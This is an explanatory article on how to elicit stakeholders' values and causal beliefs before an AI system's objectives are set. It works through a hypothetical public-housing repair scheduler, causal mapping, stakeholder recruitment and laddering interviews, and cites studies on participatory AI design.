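# Eliciting stakeholders' values and causal beliefs before an AI system's objectives are set

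## What must be known before an AI system is given an objective

Eliciting stakeholders' values and causal beliefs means asking people what matters to them, and what they think causes what, before anyone decides what an AI system should optimise. Stakeholders include both direct stakeholders, who use or run the system, and indirect stakeholders, who are only affected by it. A value is something a person or group considers important in life, such as health or privacy. A causal belief is a belief that changing one thing raises or lowers another, for instance that damp walls make children ill. The objective is what the builders make the system pursue, including its targets, constraints and the thresholds at which a score leads to a decision.

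Most of the methods come from political science, management research, environmental planning and design. Researchers have only recently begun to apply them to AI, mostly in small studies, so much of the evidence about them concerns organisations and public policy rather than software.

### What setting an objective involves

Suppose a city plans an AI system to schedule repairs in its public housing. The system will decide which crew handles each fault that tenants report, and when. The city wants "better repairs", but software cannot optimise that phrase until someone turns it into quantities. Computer scientists call this problem formulation, which *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines as the translation of a real-world problem into a prediction task. Its example is a bank that replaces "creditworthiness" with the probability that a borrower misses a payment.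 Missed payments are then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something people care about.

The city faces five such choices, and each one takes some causal belief for granted.

| Choice | In the repair system | What the choice takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Slow repairs, rather than faults that come back | Delay harms tenants more than poor workmanship does |
| Target | Days from a tenant's report to a finished job | A shorter wait makes the flat better to live in |
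| Proxy | The date on which the contractor closes the work order | Contractors close an order because they have fixed the fault |
| Constraint | No tenant waits more than 30 days | The limit will not push crews into hasty work on day 29 |
| Threshold | Crews go out the same day if the urgency score passes 80 | Faults that score below 80 do not get much worse while they wait |

A proxy that nobody acts on only needs to correlate with what it stands for. Once a system rewards the proxy, it also matters why the two are correlated. For example, closing dates may track finished repairs quite well until the city starts paying its contractors by closing date.

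Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a series of these choices that turned a company's goal of improving its sales leads into the task of predicting credit scores. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a US e-commerce group with a subsidiary that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. A project manager there wanted to improve the quality of these leads. His colleagues agreed that a good lead was one that a dealer would finance, so the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to lend. But few dealers told the company whom they had financed. The company did have credit scores, in rough ranges, for about a tenth of its leads, and market analysis, along with some word of mouth, suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan. The team therefore set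 out to predict who scored above 500.

The project stopped when the model did little better than chance near the cut-off, but the change of formulation still mattered. Almost everyone had a chance of reaching some dealer under matching, while people scoring below 500 might never reach one under the cut-off, even if dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas decline to call either version fairer, because matching would also have reproduced any biases the dealers already had. They report that nobody on the team debated the choice in these terms. It depended much more on what data the team had and what better data would cost.

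A threshold also limits what the people using it can learn afterwards. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who scores each case and sees the true outcome only if the score reaches a threshold. In bail decisions, one of its examples, a court finds out about reoffending only for the defendants it releases. If the city sends inspectors only to flats that score above 80, its inspection records will show no damp in the other flats, and a model trained on those records may underestimate how much damp those flats have.

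*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), a set of theses on applied machine learning, treats the number of cases an organisation can act on as "a political and institutional decision". It proposes that data scientists lay out the options and the consequences of each, and that stakeholders choose. But an account of consequences is a causal theory, and the data scientist's may be wrong.

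### The causal theories behind a formulation

Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* that problem formulation rests on causal theories that the people in charge have not examined. Their main example is a health-care algorithm, widely used in the United States, that selected patients for special care programmes. It was meant to improve care for people with complex needs while reducing overall costs.

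The design depended on two causal inferences. One was that special programmes for high-risk patients would lower costs across the system. The other was that patients with more complex needs would have spent more on health care in the past, whatever their background, and that nothing else affected their spending. The second inference, which made past spending seem a sensible proxy for need, was false. African American patients have had poorer access to care, among other disadvantages, and so spend less for the same degree of illness. The algorithm rated many of them as lower risk than they were and kept them out of the programmes.

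Martin and colleagues trace the error to the way people reason about causes. Managers, executives and analysts start from intuitive theories based on their own experience, and most of them have not lived like the people the system affects. In a companion paper, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) list the decisions these theories drive: which factors count and how they connect, whom the product is for, whom else it affects, and whether machine learning suits the problem at all. They argue that no individual's theory can be complete, because people cannot track feedback and delay mentally. Their lending example involves both. When borrowers repay, their group's average credit score rises and the group gets more loans, while defaults lower the score and cut off later loans. Someone who sets a credit threshold with only the first loop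 in mind will misjudge its effects over ten years.

Martin and colleagues write that the health-care error would likely not have happened if African American community members had taken part in the formulation on equal terms. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for what caused the error. The researchers who exposed the error used data, comparing risk scores with how ill the patients actually were. The case does support the narrower claim that stakeholders' causal beliefs should be written down, because the proxy looked reasonable only if one believed that spending follows need, and other people can hardly challenge an unwritten belief.

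The target can rest on an unstated causal assumption even when the proxy is sound. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) study what they call decision dependency, which arises when past decisions affected the recorded outcomes. A child-welfare hotline worker needs to know how likely harm is if the agency does nothing. This is E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome without intervention and X is what the agency knows about the case. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever the agency did at the time. Children whom services helped look safe in the records, so the model will rate similar children as low-risk. The same would happen with flats that stayed dry because the city always repaired them quickly.

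A model fitted only to the untreated cases estimates the right quantity if two conditions hold. Among cases with the same X, the past decision must not have depended on Y(0), and the agency must have left some cases untreated at every value of X. The agency cannot tell from its records whether the first condition holds, so it has to ask screeners how they decide. The condition would fail, for example, if a screener acted on a caller's tone of voice, which is not in the file.

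Zhang and Coston asked eleven language models to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment services. When the prompt gave no guidance on method, the six older models never dealt with the problem in child welfare or health care, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of health-care answers. When the prompt added a plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the newer models succeeded in 448 of 450 answers across the three settings, and the older ones in just over half. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the eleven models, graded all the code and an author checked samples, but nobody ran it. Even so, the main thing the newer models had lacked was a few sentences about the setting, which a caseworker could supply. This is somewhat urgent because analysts tend to defer to such tools. Zhang and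 Coston cite a study by the AI company Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

### Values, causal beliefs and stated preferences

It may seem simpler to ask stakeholders which system they would prefer. But a preference already has causal beliefs inside it, as a formula from attitude research makes plain:

support for a = Σⱼ vⱼ × bⱼ(a)

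Here a is an option, such as rewarding fast repairs, and j runs over the outcomes the person has in mind. The term vⱼ is how much the person values outcome j, and bⱼ(a) is the effect they expect a to have on it. According to AURA Lab's *Expectancy Value Theory*, the psychologist Martin Fishbein laid the groundwork in 1963 by describing an attitude as a person's beliefs about an object weighted by their evaluation of its attributes, and he and Icek Ajzen gave the idea its standard form in a 1975 book. The formula here replaces the belief with an expected effect so that it applies to a choice between designs.

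In the city's case, a tenant and a manager at the housing department disagree about whether the system should reward fast repairs. Both want healthy tenants. The manager thinks faster repairs shorten the time families spend with damp and broken heating. The tenant has watched crews paint over mould and leave, and expects that rewarding speed would lead to more of this. Two small causal maps would show that they disagree about how speed affects health. A neighbour agrees with the manager about health but also cares a good deal about choosing when strangers enter her home. The following invented numbers represent the three people's views, with values from 0 to 10 and effects from −1 to 1.

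| | Value of health | Expected effect on health | Value of choosing the appointment | Expected effect on that choice | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 10 | +0.5 | 1 | −1 | +4 |
| Tenant | 10 | −0.2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Neighbour | 10 | +0.5 | 8 | −1 | −3 |

A survey would record the same objection from the tenant and the neighbour, but the tenant differs from the manager only in a causal belief, and the neighbour differs from him only in a value. Figures on how often damp returns after quick jobs might change the tenant's mind or the manager's. They wouldn't resolve the neighbour's objection, because she already expects speed to help. She would want a constraint that lets tenants pick the appointment.

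The formula is a simplification and can mislead if used carelessly. Zero has to mean "no effect". If an analyst recodes the effects to run from 0 to 2 by adding 1 to each, the manager and the neighbour both score 15, and the scores no longer show their disagreement. The outcomes also have to be ends, wanted for themselves, rather than means to something else. A manager who lists "fast repairs" beside "health" may be counting health twice. The question should also name the actual option. General attitudes towards policies or institutions predict broad patterns of behaviour but not specific acts, according to *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021), so a tenant's opinion of AI in housing is probably a poor guide to her opinion of a bonus for speed.

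Values need clarifying too. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a study of people's own encounters with AI systems that went wrong, the researchers told participants that values are "principles, commitments, and qualities that matter in your work", and not matters of taste, such as preferring blue to brown. That definition still leaves the words people use for their values vague. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They note that guidelines often describe values so vaguely that developers must interpret them for each setting, with inconsistent results. Value specification is settling what a value means in the setting, how it ranks against others, and what it requires of the system. The manager and the tenant both put health at 10, but if he means fewer asthma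 attacks and she means warm bedrooms for the oldest residents, the scheduler would have to treat different jobs as urgent depending on whose meaning it used.

### Where the methods come from

A causal map is a diagram of concepts joined by arrows that shows what a person or group believes causes what. Each arrow carries a plus or minus sign. Many authors call such a diagram a cognitive map, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod did in *Structure of Decision* (1976), his book on the maps of political elites. According to a summary of the field by the software company Causal Map, Axelrod coded documents and in some cases worked out the sign of indirect effects. The signs along a path multiply, so its effect is negative only if it has an odd number of minus signs. In 1977, Michel Bougon, Karl Weick and Din Binkhorst interviewed members of the Utrecht Jazz Orchestra to settle on a list of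 factors, asked each player which ones were linked, and merged the answers into an average map.

Colin Eden brought mapping into management, where he and his colleagues used it to help people work on a problem rather than to study them. Pyrko and Dörfler, in *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, trace his approach to the psychologist George Kelly, who held that each person anticipates events through a personal system of contrasts and similarities. On this view, a map captures only part of what someone thinks about one problem at one time, and putting thoughts into words can change them. An objective derived from maps may therefore rest on beliefs that the interviews helped to form, rather than beliefs people already held.

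In 1986 Bart Kosko introduced fuzzy cognitive maps, whose links carry weights from −1 to 1. An analyst can write such a map as a matrix and simulate it. Jay Forrester had developed system dynamics, which also simulates causal diagrams, in the 1950s from his work on control systems. He showed that puzzling swings in firms' orders and stocks arose because managers ignored the feedback from their own decisions. When he turned to cities, as Martin and colleagues recount, critics objected that his model reflected his and his collaborators' assumptions and left out those of people who lived in cities. Practitioners responded by building models together with the people concerned. Martin and colleagues now make a similar objection to machine learning.

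These traditions offer little guidance on what a value means. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others developed from the 1990s, starts with that question. Designers who use it identify which values a technology affects, for indirect as well as direct stakeholders, while the design can still change.

### The order of the work

Companies seldom put these pieces together. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten of them, and found that commercial priorities such as customer value and legal compliance drive most of the contact with stakeholders. A team that wanted to use the methods in full would take these steps, and would return to earlier ones whenever the problem or the data changed:

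1. Choose the participants, meaning the stakeholders who will take part, and settle what their answers can still change.
2. Interview them about what they value, and separate means from ends.
3. Draw each participant's causal map and let the participant correct it.
4. Hold a workshop, for example with community-based system dynamics, in which a facilitator runs the discussion and records its results.
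5. Compare the maps, and separate real differences of belief from differences of wording.
6. Combine the maps into a group account that keeps the remaining disagreements visible.
7. Turn the maps and the values into targets, proxies, constraints and thresholds.
8. Decide whether the results can legitimately guide the objective, given who took part and any objections to the process.

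## Deciding who takes part, when, and what their answers can change

The city with the repair scheduler cannot interview every tenant, and no later step can make up for the people it leaves out, because a belief that no participant holds will not appear in any map. Tenants can also change less if the city consults them late. Once it has signed a contract for software that minimises days to completion, tenants may still improve the wording of the text messages, but their doubts about speed as a target come too late to change it. *The Right to AI* (2025) reports that late consultation often feels tokenistic and limits what participants can change in the basic design. In Wikinsert, one of the cases in *Participatory AI* (2025), participants were consulted early and rejected automation before the developers had built features that nobody wanted.

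### Listing the stakeholders

The health care guideline *Tackling wicked problems in infection prevention and control* gives a procedure that carries over well. The team reads the existing literature on the problem, including government reports, and drafts a list of stakeholders. At least two experts in the field check the list. The team then interviews people from a range of organisations, partly to learn who is missing. If the list is too long, the team goes back to the literature and the experts to shorten it. Finally, the stakeholders themselves rank the remaining names.

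For the repair system, the direct stakeholders would include tenants who report faults, call-centre staff, schedulers and repair crews. Indirect stakeholders are easier to forget, such as a child with asthma in a damp flat or the owner of a private flat below a leak. The ranking step won't add people who have been overlooked, because only those already on the list take part in it. One remedy is to follow a single repair from the leak to the closed work order and list everyone who waits, pays or loses something along the way. Another is to search the city's records for flats with no reported faults and find out why there are none.

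Teams often leave out indirect stakeholders even when they know about them. According to *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), participatory projects usually involve people the system clearly and directly affects, although the number of people with a looser connection to it grows with its scale. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined recruitment in 37 participatory AI projects and found that most recruited either the users of a system's output or the people who produced and labelled its data. One project built a tool for health-care workers and left out patients, who were harder to engage and less directly connected to the tool.

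### Ranking by power, legitimacy and urgency

A team with a long list of stakeholders has to set priorities. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) recommends four criteria for this. Power is the ability to impose one's will on someone else. Legitimacy is influence that seems justified even to the people subject to it. Urgency is how soon a claim needs an answer, either because time is short or because a relationship depends on it. Harm is how badly the project could damage someone's interests. The first three come from a 1997 paper by Ronald Mitchell and colleagues on stakeholders in management, and a person or group that meets two or more criteria counts as important.

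The two-attribute rule can exclude the people with most at stake. Jauhar and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether prisoners awaiting trial in India will commit further crimes. Judicial officers have legitimacy because the decision is theirs, and politicians have power. The prisoners have two attributes, because their claim is urgent and they could suffer direct harm. Under the three older criteria, they would have had only urgency and been excluded.

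Adding harm as an attribute does not solve the problem for everyone. A subtenant whose name is not on the lease lives with the damp but cannot report it, so the city has no claim from her that it could treat as urgent. She also has no power and, in the city's view, little legitimacy, so harm is her only attribute. An analyst who regarded the damp itself as urgent would give her a second attribute, which would be enough to include her. Jauhar and colleagues accept that these labels are subjective and that project managers or government departments have the authority to assign them. It therefore seems safer to use the ranking to decide whom to interview first, and to keep anyone who could suffer serious harm on the list whatever other attributes they lack. If the team still leaves a group out, it should record the reason, as some of the projects that Kim and colleagues examined did.

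### Purposive, random and snowball recruitment

In purposive recruitment, the team picks people for their role or circumstances, for instance two crew leaders, a night-shift worker and a tenant who uses a wheelchair. Even a small sample can then include members of small groups, but only groups the team already has in mind.

Random recruitment takes that choice away from the team. Organisers of public deliberation often use it to reflect the range of views in a population. It requires a list to draw from, which would leave out the subtenant, and it works poorly for small samples. If 2% of tenants are in some situation, a random sample of 30 has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of including none of them. Refusals make the sample less representative if the people who refuse differ from those who agree.

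Snowball recruitment starts with a few people who introduce the team to others. It reaches people who are not on any register and would not answer a letter from the city. But people introduce those they know, and often those they agree with.

Much of the recruitment for participatory AI resembles the snowball method, though seldom by design. The five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed all relied heavily on personal networks. Cold calls often got no reply, and one interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting any collaborations. Another made cold calls anyway, because keeping to familiar contacts meant "just talking to the same people". Kim and colleagues chose interviewees they already knew of, so the five may rely on networks more than most researchers do. Still, the pattern fits their 37 projects, most of which recruited through organisations.

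The city could combine the methods by setting a number of places for each kind of stakeholder, filling the tenants' places at random from the tenancy register, and using introductions only for people no register lists. The introductions should start from several unconnected people, such as a school nurse, a shopkeeper and a member of a repair crew.

### Affected people and those who speak for them

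An ombudsman or a civil society group is often easier to interview than the people they deal with. A housing ombudsman has seen hundreds of complaints and can recognise patterns that no single tenant could. In the prison example, Jauhar and colleagues turn to civil society groups that can represent the prisoners' interests. Some stakeholders, such as young children, cannot legally decide for themselves. But an ombudsman mostly knows the tenants who complained, and an advocacy group may have aims of its own.

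In Özesmi's *Ecosystems in the Mind*, villagers, holiday-home owners, government officials and staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) drew 31 causal maps of the Kızılırmak Delta, a wetland in Turkey. Özesmi compared the concepts each group used by calculating a phi coefficient, which is 1 when two groups use exactly the same concepts. Phi was 0.37 between NGO staff and government officials, but −0.19 between villagers and NGO staff and −0.12 between villagers and government officials. Of the twelve outside causes that villagers mentioned most, only three were also among the twelve that NGO staff and government officials mentioned most: dams, waste water from the town of Bafra, and market forces and middlemen. Most of the villagers' other causes concerned farming, such as fertiliser, subsidies and the price of fuel.

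Part of the gap may be due to sample size, since 15 villagers drew maps but only seven people in each group of officials did. It is also unclear how closely conservation officials resemble an ombudsman, whose work starts from residents' complaints. Even so, a team that asked only officials would have missed much of what villagers thought governed the delta. Asking both groups of officials would not have helped much, because they were in close contact and referred to each other in the interviews.

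Intermediaries who live locally may do better. In the other study, *Participatory Ecosystem Management Planning at Tuzla Lake (Turkey) Using Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping*, Dadaşer Çelik, Özesmi and Akdoğan collected 44 maps and found that local decision-makers' maps resembled villagers' maps. However, the researchers first interviewed village and municipality heads, who then helped them reach other people. The maps may have been similar because the heads introduced the researchers to villagers who shared their views.

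A sensible approach is to ask intermediaries who is missing and what tends to go wrong, and to ask the affected people what they value and what they think causes what. If intermediaries also draw maps, the team should keep those maps separate from the affected people's.

### When to stop interviewing

A team can decide when it has enough maps by counting how many new concepts each one adds. It makes a table with a row for each map and a column for each concept, entering 1 if the map contains the concept and 0 if it does not. It then plots the total number of different concepts found against the number of maps. The curve rises steeply at first, then flattens as people repeat what others have said.

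The order of the maps affects the shape of the curve, so the analyst averages over many random orders. The average also has an exact formula:

S(k) = Σ_c [1 − C(n − m_c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of maps collected, m_c is the number that contain concept c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k maps out of n. The fraction is the chance that k maps drawn at random all lack concept c.

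At Tuzla Lake, Dadaşer Çelik and colleagues conducted 44 interviews, which produced 206 concepts. They then calculated how many new concepts each successive interview added, averaged across 200 random orders of the interviews. After the 30th interview, each further one added fewer than two new concepts, and the number then settled at about one. They concluded that they had interviewed enough people.

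That curve had flattened a good deal but was still rising. The average number of concepts that the last map adds, S(n) − S(n − 1), equals the number of concepts found in exactly one map, divided by n. With 44 maps, a value of about 1 implies that roughly 44 of the 206 concepts, about a fifth, came from only one participant each, and a 45th interview would probably have added another concept.

When to stop is therefore a judgement about cost, and a team should set its rule before it sees the curve. It could stop, for example, once each of the last ten maps has added fewer than two new concepts. No single number of interviews suits every topic. Özesmi cites work by Carley and Palmquist in which 29 undergraduates produced up to 244 concepts about research writing, while 45 students produced 217 about choosing a tutor. The count also depends on whether the analyst treats "damp" and "mould" as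 one concept or two.

A flat curve shows that further participants of the same kind would add few ideas, but not that the participants represent a population, because each concept counts once no matter how many people mention it. At Tuzla Lake, villagers and local decision-makers drew 34 of the 44 maps, so the curve mostly reflects their ideas. The lake's weak legal protection appeared in maps by NGO staff and officials but in none by local people. If the researchers had interviewed only local people, the curve would probably still have flattened, and they would have missed this concept. Snowball recruitment can also flatten a curve early, because friends tend to share a vocabulary.

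The city should draw a separate curve for each kind of stakeholder, and should not treat a curve based on five maps as evidence of coverage. To learn what share of tenants would rather wait longer for a lasting repair, the city needs to survey a random sample of them. The curve also doesn't show whether a few dozen people can give an objective any authority.

### Writing down what is open to change

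Even a well-chosen group may have little to decide. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design AI, and interviewed 12 of those authors. Stakeholders had a say in the user interface in all 80 projects. They could give input on the type of model and its features, the objective function (the formula that training tries to minimise or maximise) or the decision thresholds in only eight, and they could not rule out AI in any. The last finding partly reflects the sample, because a project that participants had stopped would probably not have become a paper about designing AI.

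A newer count, Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026), catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and recorded participation in problem formulation in 85 of them and in governance in 72. The catalogue included only projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions, and Mushkani warns against reading the figures as estimates of how common participation is. The figures also don't measure how much influence people had. A workshop about residents' needs might count as problem formulation even if the objective stayed the same. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) still describes problem definition as mostly left to experts. Mushkani's count and the earlier review measure different things, so they cannot show a trend, but their figures for participation in model development are fairly close, at 7% (nine of 131 projects) in Mushkani's count and 10% in the earlier review.

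Delgado and colleagues advise each project to specify how much authority stakeholders will have, rather than assume that any participation is better than none. Mushkani says a record of participation should at least include the stage at which it happened, the groups who took part, the decisions they influenced, and the mechanism that turned their input into decisions. A team can write the same things down in advance. The core of such a statement for the repair system might look like this invented example.

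| Decision | What participants can change | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to automate scheduling | Open; the city may keep its human schedulers | Housing committee, before it invites bids |
| Problem and target | Open | Housing committee, before it invites bids |
| Proxy | Open, among things the city records or could record within six months | Data team, with written reasons, before training |
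| 30-day limit on waiting | Closed; the city has already promised it to tenants | Already settled |
| Score for a same-day visit | Open after a three-month trial | Housing department, after a second round with the same participants |

Tenants who read this beforehand can judge whether the exercise is worth an evening of their time. It also helps the interviewer choose questions, since a discussion about a threshold needs to cover false alarms and missed faults, which a discussion about screen design would not. And it makes it harder for the city to decide afterwards that only the convenient findings were within scope. These are reasons to expect a benefit, but Delgado and colleagues' review did not test whether such statements give participants more influence.

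Participants need to know which decisions are closed as much as which are open. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes public agencies that were legally required to use AI risk assessments, so stakeholders could discuss how to use them but not whether to. An honest statement of what participants can change would say this at the top, so that people could decline to take part or take their objection to the legislature.

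A statement written before the interviews could fix the agenda too early, since participants may show that a closed decision is the one that matters. The city can address this by letting them challenge the closed rows and by dating every revision. It will need to revise the statement anyway, because the formulation may change during the project. In the car-loan project that Passi and Barocas studied, anyone consulted only about matching people with dealers would have had no say in the later 500-point cut-off.

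This also makes the "hourglass" model that Jauhar and colleagues discuss less appealing. They borrow it from the political theorist Jon Elster, who applied it to constitution-making. It has broad participation at the beginning and end, and a small closed body in between. The model saves time, and laypeople may have little to add to much of the technical work. But teams usually settle features, objective functions and thresholds during the middle stage, so the model is acceptable only if the team must go back to participants whenever one of these changes.

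### Signs of a badly set up exercise

Some faults in how a project selects participants are visible before the first interview. In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the project leads chose the participants, and one interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". Another warning sign is the use of stand-ins, as when teams asked teachers to role-play as children, used actors trained to play patients, or recruited the company's own employees because they shared a background with the intended users.

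Of the 68 projects that elicited preferences or values, 57 met their participants only once, but people change their minds as they work through a problem. In one project on allocating resources, a stakeholder might first want resources close to home, then start to consider poverty and income after comparing pairs of options. A single early session would have recorded only the first preference. A model trained on someone's choices to vote on their behalf later can also miss such changes unless the team asks them again.

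It is also a bad sign if the people who build the model never meet the participants. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that the project's design specialists had talked to participants a lot, while "I hardly got to talk to them at all". The city's data team would then have to learn about mould from somebody else's summary. Before the first interview, the project lead should also be able to name a finding that would make the team change its target or abandon the system. Otherwise, the tenants' answers can at most affect the system's screens.

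## Interviewing people about what they value

An interview about values works best if it starts with something that happened. If the facilitator asks a tenant what she values in a repair service, she will probably say that repairs should be quick and well done, as almost anyone would. If he asks her to describe her last repair, from the day she noticed the fault, she may mention things that nobody at the city would have thought to ask about. *Co-Constructing Alignment* notes that values often guide what people do without being easy to put into words, so its researchers gave participants a diary two weeks before a workshop. They noted each time a language model's answer did not fit the situation, what they had wanted from it, and what they did next. Tenants could keep a similar diary of missed appointments and leaks that came back.

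### From a complaint to an end

Once the tenant has told her story, the facilitator uses a technique interviewers call laddering. He picks something she wanted and asks why it matters, then asks why her answer matters, and continues until she names something she wants for its own sake.

In an invented example, the tenant lives with her eight-year-old son, and water came through their bathroom ceiling in November. Two crews came, eleven days apart. "They should just come sooner," she says. The facilitator asks why that matters, and she says the wall stayed wet and the mould came back. He asks why the mould matters. "My son has asthma," she says. "He missed a week of school." He asks why that matters, and she answers as if it were obvious, "Because he couldn't breathe." That ladder ends there, so he returns to the wait and asks whether anything else was wrong with it. She says she took two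 days off without pay and could lose the flat if she falls behind with the rent. Then she remembers that the second crew let itself in with the city's key while she was at work, and she wants to know who is in her home.

The facilitator has to sort these wishes into means and ends, which he can't do from their wording alone. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, give the example of people who want to increase their knowledge, some only for a higher salary and others because they enjoy the knowledge itself. To tell the difference, the facilitator can ask the tenant to imagine that she already has whatever a wish would lead to. If she no longer cares about the wish, it was a means to that result.

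| What the tenant wants | Code | Her answer to the test |
|---|---|---|
| A crew that comes sooner | Means | If the wall were dry and she lost no pay, she could wait |
| A dry bathroom wall | Means | If damp did not affect her son, she could live with the stain |
| Her son breathing easily | End | She cannot think of anything it is for |
| No unpaid days off | Means | If the rent were safe, she would not mind a day at home |
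| Staying in the flat | End | She would want to stay even if the city offered her a similar flat |
| Knowing who comes in | End | She would mind even if she were certain that nothing would go missing |

The first thing she asked for turns out to be a means to two different ends. A quick job that needed a second visit could set back both. Her answers also contain causal beliefs, such as that mould brings on her son's asthma, and the facilitator notes these for her causal map.

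Laddering can go too far. If the facilitator keeps asking why, the tenant will eventually say that she wants a good life, and repair schedules don't obviously differ on that. Bond and colleagues define an end relative to "the situation at hand", so a workable rule is to stop at the highest answer that still helps to choose between schedules. The facilitator can also go down the ladder. If he asks how she would notice that her son was breathing easily, she might say that her son sleeps through the night, and the city would learn more about what she means by health.

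In the last part of the interview, the facilitator asks her to choose between her ends. He offers her a crew that lets itself in tomorrow or one that comes on Friday, when she is at home, and she picks Friday. If the alternative to tomorrow were three weeks away, she would hand over the key. He varies the date and finds that she would give up her say over who comes in once the wait passes about ten days. Finally, he asks what the system should never do, even if it made repairs faster for everyone else. She says it should never leave a child without heating overnight, and she keeps to this when he suggests exceptions, such as a flood in another flat. A limit that an interviewee keeps to under such questioning is a candidate for a constraint. Her wish to be at home when the crew comes is a trade-off, because she would exchange it for a shorter wait.

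### Scenarios, lists and questionnaires

The interview just described is semi-structured, meaning the facilitator prepares the main questions and follows up on whatever the tenant raises. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, weighed several methods before running workshops on an app for patients with COPD, a lung disease. They note that interviews take a lot of time and that the people interviewed do not hear each other's opinions. In the example here, the tenant would not learn that her neighbour is happy to hand over a key, or why.

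A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use, often set some years ahead, that includes indirect stakeholders. One for the city might describe a winter in which the scheduler has learned that jobs in the old blocks take twice as long and keeps putting them off. Scenarios help people judge something that does not exist yet. Ziegfeld and colleagues also like that participants can come up with their own values instead of choosing from someone else's list. But the writer decides what happens in the story. A story about a cold flat will draw out opinions on heating, but probably none on how the city uses its records of when tenants are at home.

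Printed lists of values are quick to use and remind people of things they had not thought of, but they also limit the vocabulary people use. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026) observe in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* that frameworks for responsible AI tend to settle on a few standard values, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. These may not cover everything stakeholders care about. People can also tick a value without giving anything up, so an interviewer learns little from a list alone about what they would sacrifice for it.

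Psychologists have developed standard questionnaires for comparing people's values. The best known are Shalom Schwartz's, including the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people to rate general values as guiding principles in their lives. Because everyone answers the same questions, the city could use one to check whether the tenants it interviewed resemble tenants in general, but it would learn much less about repairs. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) report criticism that such questionnaires are incomplete and don't account for context. Ziegfeld and colleagues add that many ranking methods do not record people's reasons. A tenant who rates security highly, for example, might be thinking of her lease or of the lock on her front door.

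### What people leave out

Open questions have their own weakness, because people forget much of what they want. Bond and colleagues measured how much in three experiments with business students. (They use "objective" for anything a person wants from a decision, but this paragraph uses "aim" to avoid confusion with an AI system's objectives.) The students first wrote down every aim that mattered to them in a decision. They then read a master list of about 30 possible aims, ticked those that were relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already written down. The remaining ticked aims were ones they recognised but had not named.

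| Participants with usable answers | Decision | Aims ticked, on average | Already named | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 full-time MBA students | Which MBA programme to choose, in hindsight | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 70 executive MBA students | Which MBA programme to choose, in hindsight | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 28 first-year MBA students | Which summer internship to take, while still looking | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

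In each experiment, people had failed to name slightly more than half of the aims they ticked. The internship group had a week to think, with a reminder after three days, and did no better than the others. The missing aims included important ones. In the second experiment, the students ranked their ten most important aims about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of those students, 35% had not named the aim they now ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

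Some of this could be an effect of the list, since people may tick whatever sounds sensible. As a partial check in the internship experiment, students rated their aims from 1 to 9 five days after ticking the list, and the researchers added one aim that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It scored 2.9 on average, compared with 6.8 for aims that students had only recognised and 7.4 for those they had named, so students did not approve of everything they were shown. Bond and colleagues also think the students were generous in matching their own words to the list, which would make the number of missed aims too low. It is less clear how far the results apply to tenants, who would be talking about a public service rather than their own careers. The experiments also did not test whether people who forget aims make worse decisions.

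A skilled interviewer only partly solves this problem. In the mid-1990s Keeney, one of the three researchers, interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each to find out what Seagate Software, a company newly formed from about a dozen others, should aim for. He began with an open question about hopes and plans, then asked about groups the executive had hardly mentioned, such as customers or society, and about the executive's personal aims. Afterwards he sent each executive a written list and a draft network of means and ends to correct. The combined list had 39 specific aims, of which the average executive had supplied 14, or 36%. The managers agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted, but some executives may not have cared about some of the aims, so the 36% is weaker evidence of forgetting than the experiments provide.

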